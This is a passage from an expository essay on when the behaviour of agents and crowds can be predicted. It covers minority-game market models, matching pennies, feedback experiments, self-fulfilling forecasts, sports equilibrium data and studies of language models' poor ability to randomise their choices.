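If ε is zero, this is just H, and enough speculators can reduce it to zero. If ε is positive, every speculator who trades adds to the second term. Removing the last of the imbalance would take more trading than it is worth, so some of it stays. Bianconi and colleagues state that H is zero only when ε is zero, and that in a crowded market it grows roughly as ε². *From Minority Game to Black & Scholes pricing* (2012) also finds that no solution with H = 0 exists when ε is positive.

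The exact solution is more reliable, and it also suggests why H appeared to be zero in the simulations. If 640 speculators compete over the 64 producers' orders, far more than the 266 at the threshold, the same equations give a typical imbalance of about 0.07 orders when ε is 0.01 and about 0.7 when ε is 0.1, compared with 8 without speculators. An imbalance of 0.07 would be practically invisible on a graph of H. The game also differed slightly in the 2001 simulations, where speculators had two tables each, but this is unlikely to affect whether H can reach zero.

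The remainder corresponds to the leftover nickel on Fridays, and ε corresponds to the cost of information in Grossman and Stiglitz's model. A tax on each trade has the same effect as a higher ε, so it makes the market slightly more predictable, although Bianconi and colleagues were mainly interested in whether it would make prices less volatile.

A positive ε also limits how many competitors take part. Challet and Marsili found that, above the critical ratio, the number of active speculators levels off as more become available, because almost all the newcomers watch without trading. The number of competitors who could trade on a pattern may therefore greatly exceed the number who do.

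### Agents who count their own orders

All these results assume that agents ignore their own effect on the price. The threshold depends on this assumption even when there are hundreds of agents.

Suppose an agent's first table tells her to buy, and she does. Her order raises A by 1, which lowers her payoff by 1. When she works out what her second table would have earned, she uses the same A, ignoring the effect that table's order would have had on it. On average, this makes the table she isn't using look better by 1 than it is. She may switch to it, and then the first table looks better. Much of the switching in the standard game comes from this mistake.

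*Exact solution of a modified El Farol's bar problem* (Marsili, Challet and Zecchina, 1999) studies agents who add the missing 1 to the score of the table they are using. Each agent then settles on one table. The result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent could do better by changing her strategy alone. In the 2001 market with producers, the sharp transition also disappears, and each speculator eventually either follows one table in every round or never trades.

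The outcome now depends only on the state, so anyone who has seen a state before knows what will happen when it returns. If the state is the record of recent winners, the game falls into a repeating cycle of on the order of √P states, so perhaps eight of the 64.

This predictability can survive because no one can exploit it by trading. With 101 agents and a single state, for example, if 51 agents always buy and 50 always sell, the sellers are the minority and win every time. Every agent can predict this, but a buyer who switches to selling makes the sellers the majority and still loses. A newcomer who sells makes the two sides equal and earns nothing.

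In this model, the outcome is thus easier to forecast when the agents reason better. The agents are also better off, because the two sides are more evenly matched. In a crowded game, the swings shrink substantially even if each agent makes only a tiny allowance for its own effect.

### A predictable crowd with an unpredictable total

The third premise of the argument from markets was that if nobody can forecast a group's joint outcome, nobody can forecast its members. The model gives a counterexample, even when the Predictor uses the same information to forecast the group and its members.

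In the earlier market with 64 producers and 266 speculators who ignore their own effect on the price, H is practically zero, so knowing the state doesn't help predict which side will win. But according to the equations, about 133 of the speculators never trade, because their tables would lose money. About 69 others trade in every round and always follow the same table. Only the remaining 64 move in and out of the market. Including the producers, about four-fifths of the 330 participants respond to each state in a completely fixed way.

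A Predictor that had watched this market long enough could forecast all of those participants without a mistake, but it still couldn't predict whether there would be more purchases or more sales. The fixed orders leave an imbalance in each state, which the 64 part-time speculators cancel on average. Each round's result depends on which of these speculators happen to be trading.

Agents stay fairly predictable even in the very crowded standard game, where none of them is frozen. An agent's two tables, filled in by coin tosses, agree in about half of the states, and in those states her choice is certain. A Predictor that knows her tables but not her scores can guess in the other half, so it is right at least 75 percent of the time on average, while Newcomb's problem requires only slightly more than 50 percent.

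If the Predictor also knew every agent's scores, it could work out the remaining choices and add them all up to get the outcome, at least when agents always use the table with the higher score. The inference in the third premise, from an unpredictable outcome to unpredictable agents, fails because a few undecided agents are enough to make the total unpredictable.

The outcome of a crowded game is unpredictable only to a Predictor who looks at nothing but the current state. In their 1999 simulations, Challet and Marsili found that when a state came up again, the winning side tended to be the one that had lost the last time. The agents miss this pattern because their tables don't include the previous outcome, but a Predictor who remembered it could exploit the pattern even though H was zero. Challet and Marsili concluded that, by this stricter standard, the game is free of exploitable patterns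 only at the threshold.

### How far the numbers carry over

These results depend mostly on three assumptions. The first is that agents draw their tables independently and at random, which is why 266 speculators amount to 266 competitors. If they all had the same table, they would all place the same order, and adding more of them would not help to balance the market in different states. Agents that share a model or its training may be closer to this case.

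The agents are also simple learners that choose from one or two fixed tables, keep score and never invent a new strategy. Marsili and colleagues defend this as a realistic shortcut for people who face a very complicated problem, but concede that it may not suit financial markets. Agents that can devise new strategies might need fewer competitors to remove a pattern, or might work out their own effect on the price and settle into fixed behaviour.

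Finally, the payoffs reward the minority. When Challet and Marsili reversed them so that the larger side won, every agent settled on a single strategy and kept it. Agents then had no competitive reason to abandon a pattern that others had noticed.

Changing other details of the game moves the threshold but does not remove it. In *From Minority Games to real markets*, Challet, Chessa and colleagues let traders grow richer or poorer with their results, so that successful ones placed larger orders. The market still became unpredictable at a certain point, but the critical ratio was about 0.6. The figure of 4.15 speculators per state is therefore specific to one version of the game and a poor guide to how many traders a real market needs. The dependence on the number of states is more general, and that number doubles with each yes-or-no signal that producers respond to. Ten signals instead of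 six give 1,024 states, and with one producer for each, that first version of the game needs about 4,250 independent speculators.

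## Opposed interests and self-defeating forecasts

In the minority game, whether agents ever drop a habit depends on which side the payoffs favour, the smaller or the larger. The fourth condition, opposed interests, also concerns payoffs and holds when one party's gain is another's loss. If the gains and losses cancel exactly, the game is zero-sum.

### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, Eve and Otto each put a coin on the table at the same moment. If both coins show heads or both show tails, Otto pays Eve $1. If they differ, Eve pays Otto $1.

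Suppose Eve plays heads with probability p. If Otto plays tails, he wins $1 with probability p and loses $1 with probability 1 − p, which comes to 2p − 1 on average. If he plays heads, he averages 1 − 2p. An Otto who knows p picks whichever is better and earns

|2p − 1|

a round. This is zero only if p is one half. The same calculation with the roles swapped gives one half for Otto too. When both play heads half the time, neither can do better by changing, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and the game has no other. Choosing at random with set probabilities in this way is a mixed strategy. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, mentions two everyday uses: tax authorities audit at random to deter evasion, and shops hold sales at random so that rivals and shoppers can't anticipate their prices.

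The amount |2p − 1| is Eve's exploitability, meaning how much an opponent who knows her habits can earn above the equilibrium payoff. It is 20 cents a round if she plays heads 60 percent of the time, and 76 cents if she plays heads 88 percent of the time, which is how often the language-model agent described earlier chose "buy". Even if she plays heads exactly half the time, she can be exploited if the order has a pattern. If she strictly alternates, for example, she loses $1 a round to anyone who remembers her last coin.

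But a habit loses money only when an opponent exploits it. If Otto tosses a fair coin, Eve breaks even on average whatever she does, even if she plays heads forever. Randomising wouldn't increase her winnings, but it would protect her against an opponent who looks for patterns in her play.

In a pure coordination game, being predicted helps both players. Suppose Eve and Otto want to have lunch together in a town with two cafés but can't contact each other. If Eve always goes to the one by the station and Otto knows it, they meet every day. If both toss coins, they meet half the time. Tossing coins is also an equilibrium here, since neither can do better by changing strategy alone, but both would prefer that one of them were predictable.

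### Zero-sum payoffs and negative feedback

Opposed interests don't guarantee that a pattern will disappear. Suppose two television channels compete for the same million viewers at eight o'clock, so every viewer one gains is a viewer the other loses. Each channel attracts more viewers with football than with drama, whatever the other shows. Both therefore show football every week, and each can forecast the other's choice perfectly but can't use the forecast to gain viewers.

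Patterns can also disappear without opposed interests. Drivers who choose between a bridge and a tunnel all want the traffic to split evenly. If the radio forecasts a jam on the bridge and some drivers switch to the tunnel, they shrink the jam and help the drivers who stay on the bridge.

Negative feedback erases a pattern, and it is present in the traffic example but not in the television schedule. Opposed interests can produce negative feedback, because they give a loser who notices the pattern a reason to change. But the Friday pattern would have disappeared even if the people who sold to the traders on Thursdays had never noticed their losses, because the traders' own orders moved the price. The first premise of the argument from markets therefore holds only where the competitors' actions also weaken the pattern.

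### When a few good forecasters are enough

The sign of the feedback also determines how many people have to forecast well. Suppose 100 drivers choose between the bridge and the tunnel. Out of habit, 45 take the bridge and 25 take the tunnel. The other 30 foresee this. If 5 of them take the bridge and 25 take the tunnel, traffic splits 50–50, and the 30 forecasters have cancelled the error of the other 70.

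Now suppose the same 100 people choose between two messaging apps, and each wants the one that most others use. Again 45 pick the first out of habit and 25 the second. The 30 good forecasters foresee this and join the first, so the split becomes 75–25. Their forecasts are as accurate as the drivers' were, but acting on them widens the gap from 20 people to 50.

*Rational Expectations and the Limits of Rationality* (Haltiwanger and Waldman, 1985) derives the general result that good forecasters have a disproportionate influence on the outcome when people gain by avoiding the crowd, and naive forecasters do when people gain by joining it. Economists call the first case strategic substitutes and the second strategic complements. *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements* (Haltiwanger and Waldman, 1989) applies the second case to the economy as a whole.

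Camerer and Fehr argue in *When Does "Economic Man" Dominate Social Behavior?* that a few selfish people can stop a mostly cooperative group from cooperating if their behaviour gives the others a reason to copy them. A few cooperative people can have the opposite effect on a mostly selfish group. Knowing exactly what the typical member is like may therefore not be enough to predict how the group will behave.

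### Sixty, with and without a detour

Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009), in *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback*, compared the two kinds of feedback in a laboratory. An earlier version, *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems* (Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues, 2004), describes the design in detail. The experimenters put 78 people, mostly students, into 13 markets of six. In each of 50 rounds, everyone forecast the next price. A computer then calculated that price from the average forecast, F, and added a small random shock. Seven markets had positive feedback and six had negative feedback:

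positive: p = (20/21) × (F + 3)

negative: p = (20/21) × (123 − F)

The first rule resembles a stock market, where people who expect a higher price buy more and push the price up. The second resembles a crop market, where farmers who expect a high price plant more and the larger harvest pushes the price down. Under either rule, if everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60. If the average forecast rises by 1, the price rises by about 0.95 under the first rule and falls by about 0.95 under the second.

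Participants saw past prices and their own past forecasts, but not the formula or each other's forecasts. They earned up to half a euro a round for accuracy, and nothing if their forecast was off by more than 7. No participant's earnings reduced another's, so the experiment tests feedback without opposed interests.

Suppose all six make the same mistake and forecast 70. Under positive feedback, the price is 69.5, so they still earn more than 99 percent of the maximum, but under negative feedback, the price is 50.5, so they earn nothing.

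In the negative-feedback markets, the price swung widely at first and then settled near 60, usually before the tenth round. In the positive-feedback markets, most participants' forecasts were within 5 percent of the price by the fourth round, compared with the eighth under negative feedback. But the price kept drifting above and below 60 in slow waves, and in some groups it was unclear whether it would ever settle. One participant's wild forecast could set off new swings, whereas under negative feedback the price soon recovered from such errors.

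The forecasting rules differed too. In the positive-feedback markets, participants on average expected about two-thirds of the latest price change to repeat, while in the negative-feedback markets they ignored trends. Under positive feedback, the trend survived even though everyone could see it and acted on it, because forecasting a rise helped to cause one. Negative feedback removed the trends, but anyone could still forecast that the price would be close to 60, and only the random shock was unpredictable.

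The price rules also show how large Haltiwanger and Waldman's effect can be. Suppose three participants mistakenly forecast 70. The table gives the resulting price, without the random shock, for three possible responses by the other participants.

| What the other three forecast | Price, positive feedback | Price, negative feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 70, the same mistake | 69.5 | 50.5 |
| 60 | 64.8 | 55.2 |
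| The price that actually results | 69.1 | 56.8 |

Under positive feedback, the good forecasters have to forecast 69.1 to be right, which pushes the price nearly as far from 60 as if they had made the mistake themselves. Under negative feedback, they remove about two-thirds of the error.

### The same markets with language models

*Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) repeated the experiment with six language-model agents in place of six people. The agents ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, OpenAI models current in early 2024. They saw all past prices and forecasts, along with the reasoning they had written in the last one, three or five rounds.

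Under negative feedback, GPT-4 agents given their last three rounds of reasoning took 10 to 15 rounds to reach a price of 60, and GPT-3.5 agents given the same took about 25, while people had needed about ten. The agents tended to forecast that the price would stay where it was, which made the price jump from one side of 60 to the other. Under positive feedback, the GPT-4 agents soon settled slightly above 60, while the GPT-3.5 agents followed trends and produced long, large price swings.

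One of these swings ended by accident. In round 39, while the price was rising, a GPT-3.5 agent wrote that it expected a further rise but gave a forecast 2.5 lower than its previous one. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the high sampling temperature. The lower forecast was enough to stop the rise, and the other agents followed the price down over the next few rounds.

When the GPT-4 agents could look back on only one round of reasoning, they didn't settle under either kind of feedback. Negative feedback penalizes a shared mistake, but the agents still have to learn from the penalty. These models are now old, and newer ones don't all behave alike. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) tested 15 newer models in a positive-feedback market in *Machine Spirits*, and the results ranged from stable prices to bubbles.

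### Forecasts that stay true when people hear them

If someone announces a forecast price of 70 in the negative-feedback market and everyone believes it, their acting on the forecast makes it wrong. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) proved in *The Predictability of Social Events* that acting on a forecast doesn't always make it wrong.

Let P be the announced forecast and R(P) the price that results after people react to it. The forecast is correct if R(P) = P. Grunberg and Modigliani showed that at least one such P exists if R is bounded and continuous. Continuity means that a small change in the forecast never makes the resulting price jump.

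The reason is easy to see if the price has to lie between 0 and 100. If the forecaster announces 0, the gap R(P) − P can't be negative, because the price can't fall below 0. If she announces 100, the gap can't be positive. The gap changes without jumping as the announcement moves from 0 to 100, so it must be zero somewhere in that range. In the negative-feedback experiment, it is zero at 60.

The forecaster can find this number without announcing one forecast after another. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), Grunberg and Modigliani corrected a philosopher who had read their theorem as requiring repeated announcements. Suppose farmers react so strongly that announcing a price of P produces a price of 180 − 2P. Announcing 61 produces 58, announcing 58 produces 64, and announcing 64 produces 52. Each correction doubles the error. But a forecaster who knows the formula can work out that 60 is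 correct and announce it the first time.

Knowing the formula is a demanding requirement. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that the forecaster also has to know how far people will believe her, because the correct forecast depends on it. If three of the six participants ignore her and forecast 70, an announcement of 60 produces a price of 55.2, and she should have announced 56.8. If the economy is uncertain, even a forecaster with all the relevant knowledge may have no correct forecast to announce. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

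Positive feedback can make forecasting easier. In a bank run, each depositor wants to withdraw if the others do. Before a forecaster speaks, there may be no way to tell whether a run will happen. In Palacio-Vera's model, a forecaster whom everyone believes can still be right, because her announcement determines whether the run happens.

In matching pennies, no definite forecast stays correct once it is announced, because the players' best responses switch abruptly between heads and tails. If someone announces that Eve will play heads, Otto will respond with tails, so Eve should switch to tails. If the announcement is tails, she should switch to heads. Only a probabilistic forecast can stay correct. If the announcement is that Eve will play heads with probability one half, Otto has no reason to prefer either side of his coin, and if he plays each half the time, Eve has no reason to change.

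A private forecast avoids the problem. If Otto foresees heads, says nothing and plays tails, he wins $1 and his forecast is correct. Eve may change her habit afterwards, but that doesn't make his forecast wrong. Newcomb's Predictor also keeps its forecast hidden until the agent has chosen. If both boxes were transparent, a contrary agent could falsify either forecast by taking both boxes when it saw the million and only the empty box when it didn't.

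### Two rational players who can't learn to predict each other

Otto could keep forecasting Eve if she never adapted. In *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), Dean Foster and Peyton Young asked what happens when both players adapt and are perfectly rational.

Foster and Young studied two players who repeat a game like matching pennies indefinitely. Before the first round, each payoff shifts by a small random amount and then stays fixed. Each player knows only her own payoffs. She forecasts her opponent's play from his past moves, using any method she likes, and then makes the best choice given that forecast. Foster and Young proved that in almost every such game, the players fail to learn to predict each other, even approximately. However long they play, the share of rounds in which at least one forecast probability is far from the true one does not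 shrink to zero.

In outline, the argument supposes that both players' forecasts become accurate. Neither player can then make definite choices, because the other would foresee and exploit them, so both must randomise. But a player who always makes the best choice randomises only when her forecast gives her two options exactly the same expected payoff. With her payoffs, that might happen only if her opponent plays heads with probability 0.5013. He doesn't know her payoffs, so he has no reason to choose that exact probability.

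The argument assumes that each player always chooses the better option, even when it is only slightly better. A player who chose it 55 percent of the time in such cases, and more often as its advantage grew, would randomise over a whole range of forecasts, and the contradiction would disappear. The result also requires opposed interests. Eve and Otto, whose interests are not opposed, can easily learn each other's lunch habits. Finally, the result assumes that each player learns only from the other's moves. A Predictor with a copy of the agent could also see the agent's payoffs and forecasting method, and the proof does not cover what such a Predictor could learn.

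### Tennis serves and penalty kicks

In laboratory versions of these games, people mix their strategies poorly, and Foster's experiments find that language models do too. Foster also notes that a group's overall proportions often come close to equilibrium while its individual members stay well away from it. Here again, the joint result hides how predictable the members are. Professional athletes come closer to equilibrium, perhaps because they play for high stakes and practise constantly.

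A tennis player can serve to the receiver's left or right, and the receiver tries to anticipate which. If the server mixes correctly, both directions win the same share of points, because if one won more, she should use it more often. Mark Walker and John Wooders, in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001), tested this in ten major matches, divided into 40 cases by server and side of the court. The two win rates differed significantly in only one case, and chance alone would produce about two. But the players switched direction more often than a coin toss would, so an attentive receiver could have guessed right slightly more often than against a random server.

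Penalty kicks in football allow a more direct test because the scoring rates determine the equilibrium. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta collected data on 1,417 penalty kicks for *Professionals Play Minimax* (2003). A kicker has a natural side, where he shoots better, and a weaker side. The table gives the percentage of kicks that scored.

| | Goalkeeper goes to weaker side | Goalkeeper goes to natural side |
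|---|---|---|
| Kicker aims at weaker side | 58.3 | 95.0 |
| Kicker aims at natural side | 92.9 | 69.9 |

Suppose the kicker aims at his weaker side with probability k. A goalkeeper who goes that way concedes 58.3k + 92.9(1 − k) percent of the time, and one who goes the other way concedes 95.0k + 69.9(1 − k) percent. The two rates are equal when k is 38.5 percent, and the kickers chose their weaker side 40.0 percent of the time. The same method predicts that goalkeepers should go to that side 42.0 percent of the time, and they did so 42.3 percent of the time. A goalkeeper who perfectly exploited the kickers' small deviation from 38.5 percent would prevent about one extra goal in 200 kicks. Palacios-Huerta also found no pattern in the order of a player's choices. Footballers may find it easier than tennis players to avoid such patterns, since a kicker's penalties can be weeks apart.

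Ten tennis matches are too few to reveal slight habits in how players serve. *Expertise, Gender, and Equilibrium Play* (2023), by Romain Gauriot, Lionel Page and John Wooders, used nearly half a million serves from more than 3,000 matches. Men's win rates fitted the equilibrium very closely, and women's somewhat less closely. Higher-ranked players came closer to equilibrium than lower-ranked ones, but players still switched direction too often to be random. The link with ranking fits the idea that experience teaches people to mix, though players who mix well may also rise in the rankings because they win more.

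Even a player in perfect equilibrium can be easy to forecast. A Predictor who always guesses that a kicker will aim at his natural side is right 60 percent of the time, well above the 50.05 percent that Newcomb's problem requires. Goalkeepers gain nothing by always diving that way, because kickers score often enough on that side even when the goalkeeper guesses correctly. In matching pennies, a Predictor can't beat 50 percent against equilibrium play, but only because the payoffs are symmetric and the Predictor can't see how the coin will be chosen.

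## Whether language models can act unpredictably

A penalty kicker has to know how often to aim at each side and also choose sides without leaving a pattern. These abilities are separate, so a language-model agent might work out that it should play heads half the time but still play heads every time.

### Six models play for a bigger prize

Foster tested both abilities in six small or mid-sized models, but did not test the largest frontier models. Anyone can download three of the six: Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning. The other three are commercial: Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

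The game is a lopsided version of matching pennies. Row picks Top or Bottom, and Column picks Left or Right. Each cell gives Row's prize first and Column's second.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | ku, u | u, 2u |
| Row plays Bottom | u, 2u | 2u, u |

The base prize u is $10, $100 or $1,000, and the multiplier k is 2, 4 or 8. If Row plays Top half the time, Column earns 1.5u on average from either side. Column's prizes don't depend on k, so Row's equilibrium probability of playing Top is one half whatever the size of Row's top prize. Column has to play Left less often as k grows, so that Row does equally well from Top and Bottom. If Column plays Left with probability q, Row averages (1 + (k − 1)q)u from Top and (2 − q)u from Bottom, and these are equal when q = 1/k.

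Each decision took place in a fresh conversation. The prompt described a one-time game against "another participant", with imaginary money, and didn't mention randomising. Foster rotated the letters that stood for the actions and the order in which the prompt listed them.

When the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, all six chose Top in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies at k = 8, compared with 50 percent at equilibrium. In the experiment by Goeree and Holt from which Foster took the game, 96 percent of people chose Top.

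This is expensive against an opponent who knows about it. If Row plays Top 96 percent of the time, Column can always play Right and earn

0.96 × 2u + 0.04 × u = 1.96u

instead of 1.5u. With a base prize of $100, that is an extra $46 a game.

At k = 2, the models played Top 49 to 50 percent of the time because Foster rotated the order in which the prompt listed the actions. Gemma 4, playing Row, chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 replies, and the other five models nearly always did the same. The totals look like those of random play, but a Predictor who could read the prompt would almost never be wrong.

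### Computing the odds and picking the favourite

Foster read 68 of the models' replies in full. All 12 from Qwen3.8 and all 16 from Gemma 4 worked out the equilibrium correctly, then argued for a single action. For example, when Column should play Right three-quarters of the time, many replies chose Right because it had the larger probability. One Gemma 4 reply noted that in equilibrium it would be flipping a coin, then continued, "But since I have to pick one".

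Gemini's replies contained a different error. As Row, it predicted that Column would play Left often enough to make Top worthwhile. As Column, it predicted that Row would try for the big prize, and it always played Right at the two higher multipliers. Its replies in the two roles therefore relied on contradictory assumptions about how people play.

Picking one action isn't clearly a mistake in a one-time game, since a habit loses money only if someone exploits it. Foster's second task avoids this ambiguity because it has no opponent or prizes. The prompt tells the model to choose one letter with a stated probability and the other letter otherwise.

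The models still failed. When they reasoned, four of the six chose the likelier letter every time the two probabilities differed. Of the other two, GPT-6 Luna made 6 exceptions in 960 replies, and Nemotron made 46 in 3,840. If a model is told to choose J two-thirds of the time, a Predictor that guesses J should be right 67 percent of the time, but against these models it is right almost always.

Larger models had the same problem a year earlier. In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to answer "1" with probability 0.45, and it did so in 2 percent of replies. Seven other models also went from almost never answering "1" to almost always answering it as the requested probability passed one half. Gemini 2.5 Pro strongly preferred "sun" to "moon" when asked to make them equally likely, but never chose "sun" when asked to choose it 49 percent of the time. Yang and Zhang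 also gave five models a practical problem, assigning an ambiguous RNA fragment to one of two genes. The models correctly reasoned that they should pick the first gene 40 percent of the time, then almost always picked the second.

In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3. It chose A in all 200 calls. Raising the sampling temperature can't fix this. On some tasks of this kind, the scores of the model's top two answers differed by 14 or more. At temperature T, a gap of 14 makes the first answer e^(14/T) times as likely as the second. A 70–30 split needs a ratio of 2.33, so T would have to be about 16.5, but OpenAI allows a maximum of 2.

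In Foster's game, the downloadable models became less consistent at higher temperatures when they answered without reasoning. But this moved the frequencies of their choices towards one half, whatever the equilibrium was. For Gemma 4 playing Column at k = 8, the equilibrium share of Left was 12.5 percent. Its share rose from 28.1 percent at the lowest temperature to 31.7 percent at the highest that Foster retained.

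When Jang and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to write down the whole distribution instead of drawing from it, the probabilities it gave were nearly exact. An agent's owner could therefore have the model state the probabilities and use a line of ordinary code to make the draw.

### Showing a model its own record

A model that starts every conversation afresh has no record of having already answered "heads" forty times. Foster therefore had the models make ten decisions in a row and gave them a list of their earlier choices.

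When each letter was supposed to come up half the time, the list brought five of the six models to between 49 and 55 percent. They did this by alternating, switching letters in 80 to 99 percent of consecutive decisions. A fair coin gives exactly five heads in ten tosses about a quarter of the time, so random choices would have produced five of each letter in about 12 of 48 sequences. Gemma 4 produced five of each in all 48 of its sequences, and Qwen3.8 did so in 46.

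When one of two letters was supposed to have a probability of one-third, both models chose it a nearly fixed number of times per sequence. Gemma 4 chose it exactly three times in 44 of its 48 sequences, whereas independent draws would do so in about 12. A Predictor who has counted three can be fairly sure of every remaining choice. Yang and Zhang found that a model can also balance out its earlier choices within a single reply. When asked for two answers that should each be "1" with probability 0.49, Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly always gave "0" first and "1" second.

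Tennis players also switch direction too often, but only slightly. For these models, the record replaced one exploitable habit with another. To exploit these habits, an opponent needs only to remember the last move or keep a count.

### How training narrows the choice

Developers first train a language model to continue text from the internet and elsewhere, which produces a base model. They then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly, a stage often called alignment or instruction tuning. This later training appears to cause much of models' difficulty in acting unpredictably.

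In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with four aligned versions. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the aligned versions strongly favoured 7, while the base version came much closer to an even spread. When the models wrote ten such numbers in a row, the aligned versions mostly avoided repeats. The base version's sequences most often contained three repeats, as truly random sequences of that length do.

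West and Potts also had the models play against a program that could see the probabilities of their next move and countered the most likely one. In hide-and-seek with seven hiding places, a perfectly random hider escapes 86 percent of the time. The larger base model escaped 75.5 percent of the time, while Meta's own aligned version of it escaped only 31 percent. In rock-paper-scissors, every version lost more rounds than it won, but the base models lost by the smallest margins.

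Those results don't show which part of the later training is responsible. Jang and colleagues tested OLMo 2, whose developers released a copy of the model from every stage of training. They measured error as the share of a model's answers that would have to change to match the requested distribution. A model that always says A when it should say A 70 percent of the time scores 0.30. The average error over five tasks was 0.24 for the base model and rose to 0.32, 0.41 and then 0.44 over the three later stages.

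In a further test, they added only part of the instruction tuning to a base model, by moving its internal numbers a fraction of the way towards the tuned version's. The error grew with the size of the step, and kept growing when they moved the numbers past the tuned version's. Extra training alone did not cause the increase. A version of Qwen2.5 with trillions of additional tokens of ordinary training, mostly for programming, had an error of 0.17, compared with 0.20 for the base model and 0.54 for the instruction-tuned one.

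One plausible reason, suggested by Yang and Zhang, is that developers train models on questions with a single correct answer and reward them for giving it. On such a question, a model that is 60 percent confident in one answer does best by always giving that answer. The same habit is a disadvantage in matching pennies. But base models are already far from perfect randomisers, so later training seems to amplify an existing weakness.

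### Ten biased characters make a fair coin

Prompting can restore some of the lost randomness. *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025) proposes a method in which the model first writes a random string of characters and then calculates its choice from the string. For example, it adds up the characters' numeric codes and plays heads if the total is even.

The string can be quite biased and still work. Suppose each character has an even code with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The total of n codes is then even with probability

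1/2 + 1/2 × 0.4ⁿ

The value is 0.7 with one character, 0.58 with two, and 0.50005 with ten. Misaki and Akiba prove a similar result for characters that depend on one another, as they do in a model's output, provided the model combines them in a more elaborate way.

Researchers tried the method on five models, including GPT-4o. When the models simulated a coin that should land heads 30 percent of the time, the method reduced the mismatch between requested and actual frequencies by 85 to 98 percent. The best results matched the requested frequencies about as closely as a computer's random-number generator would. In 100-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against ten programs designed to find patterns, a model using the method roughly broke even, but it lost when the prompt merely told it to choose randomly.

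Jang and colleagues had less success with GPT-4o when they led it step by step through a sampling procedure that required it to pick a random number. Its number between 1 and 100 was 42 in 78 percent of calls. The string method probably avoids this bias by spreading the choice over many characters, so that no single favoured character decides the result. However, models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) often get the method's arithmetic wrong, and the bias returns if a model uses only the first character.

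The method also depends on the software's random draws. Because of these draws, a Predictor's copy of the agent writes a different string from the real agent's, so the copy is of little help. At a temperature of zero, however, a copy with the same prompt would normally write the same string and make the same choice.

### A random number the model may ignore

The simpler remedy is to give the model a tool that generates random numbers. Foster's tool returned a number between 0 and 1, and each model decided whether to request one and how to use it. In the task with stated probabilities, all six models used the tool nearly every time. Their average errors fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3, about what chance alone would produce in samples of that size.

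In the game, the models first had to decide to act randomly. The table shows how often each model chose Top at k = 8, where the equilibrium frequency is 50 percent. It also shows how much an opponent could gain above the equilibrium payoff across all versions of the game.

| Model | Top, no tool | Top, with tool | Opponent's gain, no tool | Opponent's gain, with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95.0% | 55.0% | 25.8% | −1.5% |
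| GPT-6 Luna | 97.5% | 58.3% | 23.6% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 98.9% | 78.1% | 15.9% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 99.4% | 73.7% | 21.5% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.7% | 99.0% | 24.1% | 11.1% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 96.9% | 52.8% | 56.2% | 13.7% |

To estimate the gains, Foster used half of a model's replies to each prompt to pick the opponent's best action, then checked what that action earned against the other half. With the tool, the opponent still gained about 4 to 14 percent against four of the models. The gains against Haiku and Luna were too small to distinguish from zero. But the samples for those two were small, and an opponent who knew their exact probabilities might gain as much as 14 percent against Haiku and 18 percent against Luna.

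Gemma 4 requested a random number in 98 percent of games at k = 2, where it had no reason to prefer either action. At the higher multipliers, it did so in only 7 percent, because it treated one action as the right answer. Nemotron requested a number in almost every game but used the wrong probabilities. As Column at k = 8, it played Left in 30.6 percent of games instead of the equilibrium 12.5 percent. An opponent who always played Top against it would average 3.14u, compared with 1.875u in equilibrium.

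An earlier paper, *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025), tested whether models choose to randomise when they don't have to generate the randomness themselves. Five models raced imaginary horses against each other in a game where the equilibrium is to pick at random among the remaining horses. Before each move, the software offered each model a randomly chosen horse. Weaker models mostly ignored the offer, even when the prompt told them that random choice was the equilibrium. Stronger models accepted it more often when told this, but went back to deliberate choices against weak opponents, whose habits they could exploit.

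If the owner knows the right probabilities, she can put them in the instructions and supply the tool, and the model will follow them closely. If she leaves the strategy to the model, the tool helps only when the model recognises that it should be unpredictable and calculates the right probabilities.

### Learning from an opponent who punishes habits

None of these models had any stake in the game. A reasonable objection is that training could teach them to randomize their moves, if they played thousands of games in which being predictable lost. Poker programs are evidence for this. They compute how often to bet, call or fold in each situation, largely by playing against themselves, and a random-number generator then picks the action.

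Matching pennies shows why training a program against itself can work. Suppose each player always chooses the best reply to the other's past record. If Eve has played heads too often, Otto plays tails. As tails pile up in his record, Eve switches to tails, and over time both players' shares of heads approach one half. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) point out in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that idealised versions of this training provably lead to an equilibrium that nobody can exploit, but they found that a real program can fall far short of it.

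They attacked KataGo, a Go program that learned by playing against itself and plays far better than the best humans. Go should be an easier case than poker. Both players see the whole board and take turns, so a perfect player doesn't need randomness and only has to avoid mistakes that an opponent can foresee.

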